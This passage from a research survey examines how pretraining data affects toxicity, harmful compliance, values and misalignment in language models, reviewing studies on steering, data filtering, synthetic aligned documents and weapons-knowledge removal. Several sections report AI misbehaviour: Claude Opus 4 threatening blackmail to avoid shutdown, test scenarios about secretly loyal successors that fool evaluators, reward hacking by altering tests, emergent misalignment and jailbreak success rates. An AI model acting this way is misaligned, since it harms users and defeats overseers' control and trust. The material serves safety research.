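| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

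The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model without steering, but less toxic on both tests with weak steering. The advantage was large on ToxiGen, where weak steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity more than strong steering reduced the C4 model's, and at a lower loss.

On RealToxicityPrompts, much of the advantage disappears after accounting for the damage to general ability. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had similar toxicity scores and similar losses. Strong steering removed more toxicity from the 4chan model than from the C4 model, but it also raised the loss more (by 0.61 versus 0.28), so the larger reduction is not an obvious sign that the concept had become easier to isolate.

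The results from preference training matter more in practice because developers use it widely in post-training. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the C4 model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% 4chan model scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. Their ToxiGen scores were 38.9 and 27.5. After training on good answers alone, the two models differed much less, scoring 39.3 and 37.6 on ToxiGen.

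It is uncertain how far this result extends. The benefit under steering peaked at 10% 4chan text and then shrank, although the models with more 4chan text still did better than the C4 model. C4 is unusually clean. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of its documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's training data, so an ordinary web corpus may already contain enough abuse to teach a model the concept. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens might need only a tiny share of toxic text. A journal corpus is probably even cleaner than C4 and seems the most likely to have too little.

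Li, Chen and colleagues also didn't compare 4chan with an equal amount of polite forum text. The 4chan models were trained on more text in total, and much of the added text was informal conversation, which C4 may lack for reasons unrelated to toxicity. That comparison would show whether the abuse itself helped.

The method also carries a risk, because without steering the 4chan model is more abusive. In a test with 200 harmful requests and automatically generated text designed to defeat refusals, attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both unsteered models. Strong steering lowered this to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, but chance could account for much of the difference between the two models.

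### Labelling the bad text

Unlike the 4chan posts, every passage in conditional training carries a label that marks it as desirable or undesirable. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier to score each sentence in 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on all of the text, including the markers. When they used the model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

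Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate a blend of both kinds of text:

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

If markers label the good and bad sentences in the training data, the model can learn the two kinds separately and write only the good kind. It still learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from the bad sentences, because it uses the same parameters for both.

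The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples fell by 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Filtering also worked well, but the filtered model was worse than the ordinary one at predicting the last words of passages in LAMBADA, while the model with markers was slightly better. A harsher method, which trained the model to give the tokens of toxic sentences a low probability, resisted hostile prompts best but made the model very bad at LAMBADA.

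Korbak and colleagues also found that markers reduced toxicity more when used from the start. A model trained normally on the first half of the data, with markers added only for the second half, remained more toxic than one trained with markers throughout. Markers didn't make a model safe against a determined user, though. The researchers had another language model write provocative prompts for ten rounds, building on those that had worked, and the replies were still getting more toxic at the end.

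One classifier both labelled the training text and graded the results, so any abuse it missed would also be missing from the score. Li, Chen and colleagues used Perspective to score their larger models trained with two similar labelling schemes. The labels cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 with one scheme and 19.0 with the other, but lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively.

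### Rewriting it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with rewriting to address harmful content in general, including fraud and malware as well as abuse. Classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The team kept documents that scored 0 and had a language model rewrite those that scored from 1 to 3. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

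They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson. They also scattered a special warning token across 5% of positions in the original harmful documents. During generation, a program looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning token, and chooses the most probable of the rest.

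All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through the same kind of instruction training, which included examples of refusals. They then refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers next trained them on school mathematics problems and tested them again, because even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
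| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens added | about 8% |

Removing everything harmful made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later row of the table adds a new measure to the ones above, so the table doesn't show what any of those additions would achieve alone. The refusals and moral lessons also directly demonstrate the behaviour that the test rewards, so they might have helped just as much in a corpus with no rewritten documents.

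The unfiltered row is relevant to science-only training because its corpus was educational and technical text: FineWeb-Edu, programming questions from Stack Overflow, mathematical web pages and the synthetic textbooks of Cosmopedia. Before any post-training, the model trained on it still complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model with all the safety measures, so educational text evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse.

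These measures had little effect on ordinary test scores. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered data and 42.9% with the rewriting, refusals and moral lessons. Factual recall on TriviaQA fell from 35.2% to 33.3%, possibly because rewriting loses details. The printed opening of the lynching conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. *Safety Pretraining* applies its measures from the start of training, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines whether starting at a different point would work better.

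### Harmless speech that classifiers flag

Filters, labels and rewriting all depend on a classifier to find toxic text, and classifiers make some mistakes much more often than others. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the test of that name, warns that its measure of toxicity may rely too much on particular words, and so miss subtle prejudice and flag harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues describe two ways that toxicity classifiers can wrongly flag text about or by minorities. A classifier may treat the word "gay" as a warning sign even in a friendly sentence, because the word is common in abusive comments. Classifiers also give higher toxicity scores, on average, to African-American English.

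Filtering turns these errors into gaps in the corpus. Suppose that 1% of harmless documents are in a certain dialect, and that a classifier wrongly flags 30% of them but only 5% of the others. After filtering, the dialect's share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.70}{0.01 \times 0.70 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.74\%$$

so the model sees about a quarter less of it, relative to everything else, although none of the deleted text was abusive. In their experiments, Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting text in general, and that the damage was greatest for text by and about marginalised groups. Such a model may struggle to write about these groups even in a positive way.

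Checking a model's output instead of filtering its training data doesn't avoid the problem, because the check also uses a classifier. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and others in which using a toxicity classifier on output harmed the modelling of underrepresented communities' language more than filtering the data did.

Later projects have tried to use better classifiers. Korbak and colleagues chose one trained on Jigsaw's dataset for studying unintended bias. Maini and colleagues used a language model that scores a whole passage and generates a reason for the score, which should help with words that are offensive only in some contexts. But language models also make strange mistakes. One that the team tried and rejected gave an article about motorised sunglasses a score of 4, with self-harm and radiation exposure listed as reasons.

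Their final system combined a language model with a smaller classifier and took the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. They judged accuracy by agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores, so their tests can't reveal a prejudice that the system shares with GPT-4o-mini.

Rewriting a harmless page about gay history that was wrongly flagged as toxic keeps the subject in the corpus, but rewriting a wrongly flagged conversation in African-American English may preserve only the content and probably loses the dialect. Labeling the conversation as toxic instead keeps the original wording, but it may teach the model to associate the dialect with harm, and then to avoid the dialect whenever a developer steers the model away from text with that label. Researchers could test for these effects by comparing how well models trained with each method predict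 text in different dialects.

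## Does a model take its values from what it reads?

A model that avoids toxic language can still favour one political party or advise a manager to hide a safety fault. People call such tendencies the model's values, whether or not the model cares about anything. They are harder to measure than insults because they appear only in what the model recommends or chooses.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Haslett and others, which found that Chinese language models tended to take positions typical of the American centre-left, except on censored subjects. Chinese developers have no obvious reason to teach these positions deliberately, so the positions may well have come from the models' training corpora. But those corpora may also contain answers written by American assistants, whose leanings could come from post-training. Comparing finished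 models can't separate these influences. That requires models that differ only in their training corpora, and the fullest experiment of that kind varied text about AI, not politics.

### Changing only the text about AI

A base model told that it is an AI continues the text based on how AIs behave in its training data. Web text includes stories about machines turning on their makers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model trained mostly on text about badly behaved AIs may behave badly when told it is an AI, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment. Phi-1.5's mild answer to the prompt about a self-aware AI fits this idea, but it is only one answer.

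In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of DataComp-LM's web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The first model was trained on the ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of other pages. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs facing difficult choices, which made up about 1% of the data. The AI chose a misaligned action in one model's documents and an aligned action in the other's. Their formats included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and summaries of film plots.

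The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals while fooling the evaluators. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks that action.

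Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from existing material on AI safety. The researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and podcasts. They generated none for the 1,503 scenarios based on a textbook, so they could test whether the effect carried over to new questions.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Matching scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
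|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect was just as strong on the held-out scenarios, so the model can't simply have memorised which action to choose in each scenario. However, the same language model wrote both sets of scenarios and they cover similar dangers, so this is evidence of transfer to related questions, not to every kind of good conduct.

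Part of the result follows from simple counting. Suppose a corpus contains *b* passages in which an AI behaves badly and *g* in which it behaves well. A model with no other clue would predict bad behaviour with probability *b*/(*b* + *g*), just as it would repeat a falsehood as often as its corpus does. After a developer adds *n* good passages or *n* bad ones, the prediction becomes

$$\frac{b}{b+g+n} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{b+n}{b+g+n}$$

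With 45 bad passages, 55 good ones and 400 additions, these come to 9% and 89%. The 9% matches the experiment because I chose the numbers to make it match, but the 89% is far above the observed 51%. Something else must have limited the effect of the bad examples.

### How close the baseline is to guessing

A model that picks at random scores 50% on this test, which makes the 45% for ordinary web text hard to interpret. If a model guessed in four-fifths of the scenarios and chose the aligned action in three-quarters of the rest, it would score

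$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.45$$

and nobody would call it inclined to misbehave. Small models also tend to prefer whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference of this kind among their models. They had also taken its pretrained version from an earlier project, while they trained the others themselves.

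The fall from 45% to 31% when text about AI was removed is therefore less secure than the fall to 9%. It is still hard to dismiss, because a model that has read almost nothing about AI should understand these scenarios less well and guess more often, which would push its score up towards 50%.

### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, using about 2.15 million example conversations followed by some 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in the last 1% of base-model training. These versions were trained on roughly a tenth as much synthetic text as the models that had it throughout. The table gives misalignment rates on the matching scenarios. In the tests after post-training, the prompt also described each model as a helpful, honest and harmless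 assistant.

| Examples added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | Final stage only | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | Final stage only | 73.5% | 42.6% |

The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. With the same post-training and the same prompt, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Training on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming left these rates roughly unchanged.

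Late insertion worked almost as well as insertion throughout, so a developer could try it on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. The late versions are also the best evidence that bad examples can teach bad choices, because 67% and 74% are well above chance.

Surprisingly, the model that read misaligned examples from the start had a misalignment rate of 20.9% after post-training, well below that of the baseline model, which had no added documents. On the held-out scenarios, the rates were 14.5% and 31.3% respectively. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Li, Chen and colleagues similarly found that 4chan posts made models more toxic at first but easier to steer away from toxicity. The explanation is incomplete, because models that read the misaligned examples late in training remained worse than the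 baseline. The early-exposure model's misalignment rate also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and the researchers found no clear reason for this. They trained each model only once, so this could be an accident of one run.

The post-training was also poorly matched to the test, since its safety examples dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test scenarios are about deception and power. Better post-training might have lowered the baseline's misalignment rate much further. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, had a misalignment rate of 7.7%, slightly lower than that of the model with aligned examples throughout. OLMo 2 was also far better at ordinary tasks, averaging 64% on seven tests compared with the baseline's 49%. Special documents may be one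 of several ways to reach a low misalignment rate.

Models trained with the aligned documents did modestly worse on general ability, but the losses were uneven. The average on those seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were inserted late. The PIQA score fell from 66% to 55%, not far above chance. When the researchers added the same documents to the corpus without text about AI, the PIQA score stayed at 66% but the score on school mathematics fell. With only one run per model, it is hard to say which of these losses the documents caused.

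### Good robots in fiction

Tice and colleagues tested whether stories about kind machines teach a model good behaviour, as stories about hostile ones may teach it bad behaviour. Starting from the corpus without text about AI, they tried two collections of stories during midtraining. One contained 5,219 works of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about an admirable being whose name was a token the model had never seen. The prompt then told the model that it was one of these beings.

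Neither collection reduced misalignment nearly as much as the synthetic documents written for the test scenarios. The models trained on stories about the invented being were less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary web text. But that model's training data also included the usual text about AI, which the story models' data did not, so the difference can't be attributed to the stories alone.

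The documents may have worked better than the novels because they resembled the test. They described an AI in the same sort of predicament and explained why it chose as it did. Most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters. The rewritten books averaged about 169,000 tokens each, and in many of them the AI wasn't the main character. Tice and colleagues also suggest that generalizing from a loyal friend on a raft to an AI that refuses to copy itself to an outside server may be too hard for a small model. A fair comparison would put the same predicaments into both stories and articles, with equal amounts of text about what the AI does.

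### When bad advice spreads

In emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly in one narrow way starts to behave badly in many others. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code. It went on to endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny, though its new training data concerned none of these subjects. Developers often give models narrow extra training, so a corpus that made models resistant to this effect would be valuable.

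Tice and colleagues tested for such resistance by training their four main models on answers containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus gave consistent protection. Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs had changed how one model usually acted, but the change was not hard to undo. After that model learned to give risky financial advice, it was asked what it would do as ruler of the world and recommended absolute censorship.

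In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found some influence of pretraining in a much more artificial setting. They built a language of symbols in which each prompt represents a series of steps and each task asks for particular steps. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last step or the first. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is better. They pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on both kinds of answer, then trained it to give aligned answers everywhere. Next, they trained it to give misaligned answers to one task in one domain and measured how far those answers spread to other domains.

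On the task that was hardest for the model, the spread grew from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. The spread also grew as a proportion of the misalignment rate at the source, from 20% to 37%, so more thorough misalignment at the source doesn't fully explain the increase. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% for every mixture.

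This gives weak support to the idea that a cleaner corpus limits the damage from later training. Even the cleanest mixture was about a third misaligned, so the experiment didn't test a model that had seen no bad examples. Real misbehaviour may spread because a model has learned from its corpus that certain kinds of bad conduct go together, as they often do in fictional villains. The experiment couldn't test this either, because the symbols in its artificial language have no moral content.

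Askin and colleagues also found that values can pass between models through text unrelated to those values, which researchers call subliminal learning. They trained one model, the teacher, to give harmful advice or criticism about medicine or sport. They then trained a copy of the original, well-behaved model, the student, on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. Before this training, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions. Training on the teacher's answers on a broad range of subjects raised the rate to 57.6%, and even training on its solutions to mathematics problems raised it to 25.6%.

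Mathematics written by a model can therefore pass on some of that model's bad habits, though apparently fewer than general prose does. It matters that the teacher and student began as the same model. The experiment doesn't cover training a new model from scratch on textbooks written by another model.

### Compassion for animals

Most developers already train their models to be honest and harmless, so it is hard to see what more documents on those subjects add. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals because developers have paid it little attention. They had a language model write about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent organisations consider, without telling anyone to care about animals. They reported, for instance, that researchers had found that AI systems trained to be helpful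 and honest develop empathy for non-human beings.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a finished model from Meta, on these documents and another copy on questions and compassionate answers about animals. Both copies answered 26 questions, on subjects from farming to unfamiliar species, and another language model judged the answers. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

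The gap is weak evidence of which format works better, because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens and the second on 0.19 million. The result does show that a small amount of dry, report-like prose can change which moral considerations a model raises. Documents that linked compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. With the same template, documents written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for documents by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for those by Grok 4 Fast, though each figure comes from a single training run.

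Some of the compassion carried over to people. On a separate set of questions about human welfare, a model trained on the animal documents scored higher than one trained on similar documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. Scores for power-seeking and on HellaSwag didn't change significantly. The human-welfare set had only 15 questions, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for results that would look significant by chance.

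The effect also faded with further training. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training on unrelated subjects, the copy trained on documents led by only 47.9% to 41.7%. After 5,000 examples there was no real difference, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%. The copy trained on answers had begun to give more compassionate answers, perhaps because the later training improved how it answered questions in general.

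This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, whose aligned documents kept their effect through far more post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added their documents after the model's instruction training. But in the experiment on linking compassion to AI, they started from a base model, and ordinary instruction training greatly reduced the effect there as well. The amount of text may also explain the difference. Even the late-insertion models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a hundred times as many as the animal model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small set of added parameters, not the whole model. No experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

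### Claude's blackmail and the stories behind it

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional business. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, the emails revealed that an executive was about to take the model offline and implied that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in up to 96% of scenarios that put its goals or existence at risk. Silicon Canals points out that this figure comes from a constructed test and doesn't measure how often a model would do such a thing in normal use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from across the industry sometimes took similar actions in these fictional dilemmas.

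In May 2026 Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Its researchers had first suspected that post-training was accidentally rewarding the behaviour. They came to think that it came from the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to discourage it. At the time, nearly all of Claude's alignment training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for a model in control of an email system.

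Some headlines overstated the certainty of this explanation. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, names fictional stories online as the cause. The technical post, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), says only that the model "most likely learned" the unsafe behaviour from such stories. Gaps in later training are also part of the explanation, since the stories would have done less harm if that training had covered the right situations.

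Anthropic's remedy was to add training material, and it didn't depend on removing the stories. Training Claude on examples of safe behaviour helped only a little, according to The Indian Express. Including admirable reasons for acting safely worked better, as did adding conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives principled advice. Thubron (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that the company also used documents about Claude's constitution (its written statement of principles) and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in testing.

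Good examples might suppress blackmail whatever its cause, so their success doesn't confirm that hostile stories caused it. A direct test would be to retrain the model without those stories and repeat the email scenario. The experiments by Tice and colleagues make Anthropic's account more plausible, because removing text about AI lowered misalignment, but their models were far too weak to run an email account.

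Anthropic also reports that stories about admirable AIs helped, while Tice and colleagues saw little benefit from theirs. Claude is much more capable than the models Tice's group trained and may be better at drawing a general lesson from a story. Anthropic also combined stories with explicit principles, and it reports that principles and demonstrations work best together.

### Objections to shaping values this way

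Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, so a model may pick the right answer and still act differently when it has tools, a goal and hours to work. Tice and colleagues concede this, and say that their models lack the skills for more realistic tests. They tried to check that their scenarios measure something real by testing GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the scenarios have recognisable right answers, but also shows how easily a capable model can tell which answer its examiners want.

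Their post-training left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a method leading developers now use heavily. This method rewards success, so it can reward cheating that works, and a tendency learned from documents might not survive it.

Removing text about AI could do particular harm at that point. Suppose a model in training can pass a programming exercise by altering the tests instead of fixing the program. A model that has never read about such tricks may try them less often. But if it tries one and is rewarded, it has little basis for judging whether the trick is an accepted shortcut or a serious breach of trust, because the deleted text contained most of what people have written on that question. The reward may then teach it something worse than its developers intended. Such a model would also give poor advice about the risks of AI.

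Personality tests give this argument some support. Tice and colleagues asked their base models thousands of multiple-choice questions, such as how to respond to a user who wants to destroy someone's business in revenge. The model trained without text about AI scored higher than the ordinary model on traits such as psychopathy. They attribute this to its scores moving towards chance, as expected from a model with no clear idea of how an AI should behave. Post-training removed most of the differences between models on these traits.

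There is also a more basic difficulty, which is that good behaviour in a document may have two explanations. The AI it describes may be sincerely aligned (*A*), or it may be pretending until it gets a better opportunity (*S*). If training works roughly like weighing hypotheses against evidence, the documents *D* change the odds according to Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid S)}$$

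A story that ends before the AI has any real chance to seize power is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. Stories in which an AI passes up real opportunities raise the odds in favour of *A*. If a pretender would take each opportunity with a probability of 5%, then 50 refusals in a row have a probability of 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, under *S*, and they multiply the odds in favour of *A* by 13. If the pretender were more patient, it would take many more refusals to shift the odds by the same amount. This reasoning covers only what a model expects of AIs in general. A capable enough system could work out for itself that resources and staying switched on are useful, without having read a story about it.

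### What this implies for a science-only corpus

None of these experiments used a science-only corpus. Even the corpus without text about AI included novels, news and forum posts on every other subject, so any conclusion about science-only training is an inference.

A science-only corpus would leave out most stories about hostile machines, which ought to help if *Alignment Pretraining* is right about ordinary web text. But it would still contain text about AI. The keywords that most often triggered the researchers' filter were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", and researchers post many papers on both to arXiv, a main source for Galactica. Some of those papers describe AI systems that deceive their developers or cheat in training. A science-only corpus might therefore exclude fictional accounts of AI misbehavior but keep the more detailed technical ones, perhaps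 as a larger share of the whole. To remove those, its developer would have to filter AI research separately.

Scientific prose also conveys values, so leaving opinion pieces out of a corpus doesn't remove all the opinions. The animal documents worked even though they read like reports and gave no moral instructions. By the same reasoning, a model trained on text that mentions animals mainly in the methods sections of biomedical papers might learn to treat them as laboratory supplies. Nobody has tested this, and a model can also learn indifference to animals from a broad corpus, in other ways.

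Removing text about AI also appears to be less effective than adding aligned documents. With aligned documents in the corpus throughout and the same post-training, removing the other text about AI lowered the misalignment rate only from 9.3% to 7.3%. A developer could add such documents to a science-only corpus, written as papers or textbook chapters to match the rest. But they would say a lot about evaluators, deception and why people want control over machines. If the developer had chosen science to keep the model ignorant of people, as Kumar and Garrabrant proposed, these documents would teach it some of what the corpus was meant to leave out.

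## How completely can filtering keep something out?

No filter removes all the unwanted text, such as AI research, from a scientific corpus, and every filter also removes some text that it should keep. How much these errors matter depends partly on how rare the unwanted text is.

### The arithmetic of rare documents

Suppose a corpus holds one billion documents and 1% of them are unwanted. A filter catches 95% of the unwanted documents and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. In millions of documents, the result is:

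| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Wanted | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The filter removes 9.5 million unwanted documents and misses half a million. It also removes 49.5 million good ones, so only 16% of what it removes is unwanted. The corpus started with 99 good documents for every unwanted one, so wrongly removing even 5% of the good ones removes more documents than the total number of unwanted ones.

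Researchers call the 95% the filter's recall and the 16% its precision. They often combine the two in a single score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The filter's F<sub>1</sub> here is 0.28. On a test set in which half the documents were unwanted, the same filter would have a precision of 95% and an F<sub>1</sub> of 0.95. A high score on a balanced test is therefore a poor predictor of how much good text the filter will remove from a real corpus.

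One remedy is to have a second filter recheck everything the first one removed and restore whatever looks harmless. If the second filter has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the number of good documents lost falls from 49.5 million to about 2.5 million, but the number of unwanted documents left in the corpus nearly doubles, to 975,000.

### Removing knowledge about weapons

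In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples. They then tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to such weapons.

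Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin over guessing shrank by a third:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, these scores imply that the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one 7.7%. The filtered model therefore had two-thirds of the unfiltered model's measured knowledge, which was small to begin with. At the chosen threshold, the filter caused no significant drop on any harmless test, including general knowledge, prose and code. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

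Test scores weren't enough to choose the classifier. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones. On these, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had an F<sub>1</sub> of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples had 0.94. But when they added the larger model as a second step after the smaller one, a model trained on the filtered corpus scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. They used the small classifier alone.

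In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered more strictly and concentrated on biology. Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can undo safeguards added in post-training, often within a few hundred steps. They reasoned that teaching a model knowledge it had never learned would be harder than removing such a safeguard.

The filters used a list of terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 specialist documents. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. Like the keyword list that Tice and colleagues used for text about AI, it caught a lot of harmless material. A weaker version sent the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Searching for words takes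 little compute, and the classifier had to read only the flagged documents, so filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on the non-biology subjects of MMLU or on tests of common sense and reading.

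This is a much stronger result than Anthropic's. One likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Anthropic looked for a threshold that left useful abilities intact. The tests also differed. Anthropic used questions from the same collection, so some of the accuracy that remained after filtering may have come from test-taking tricks.

### How long the ignorance lasts

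O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up.

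This isn't much protection in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.1% of what the models had already trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think finding suitable text would be the greater obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material.

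Filtering did not stop models from using facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models lacked the knowledge without the passages but did well with them, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering out biology leaves a model able to read and apply a biology paper, and a model with a search tool can find such papers itself. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the passages, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of them worked when the researchers both supplied the passages and trained the models further.

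O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could use this weakness by connecting the filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only. Everyone else would use the filtered model without the database.

These results seem to conflict with those on toxicity, where removing all harmful text made Maini and colleagues' model slightly easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering removes knowledge more easily than tendencies. A specialised fact is precise and appears in few documents, so deleting those documents can remove it. A model needs no exact knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, and it can pick up such tendencies almost anywhere in its training data.

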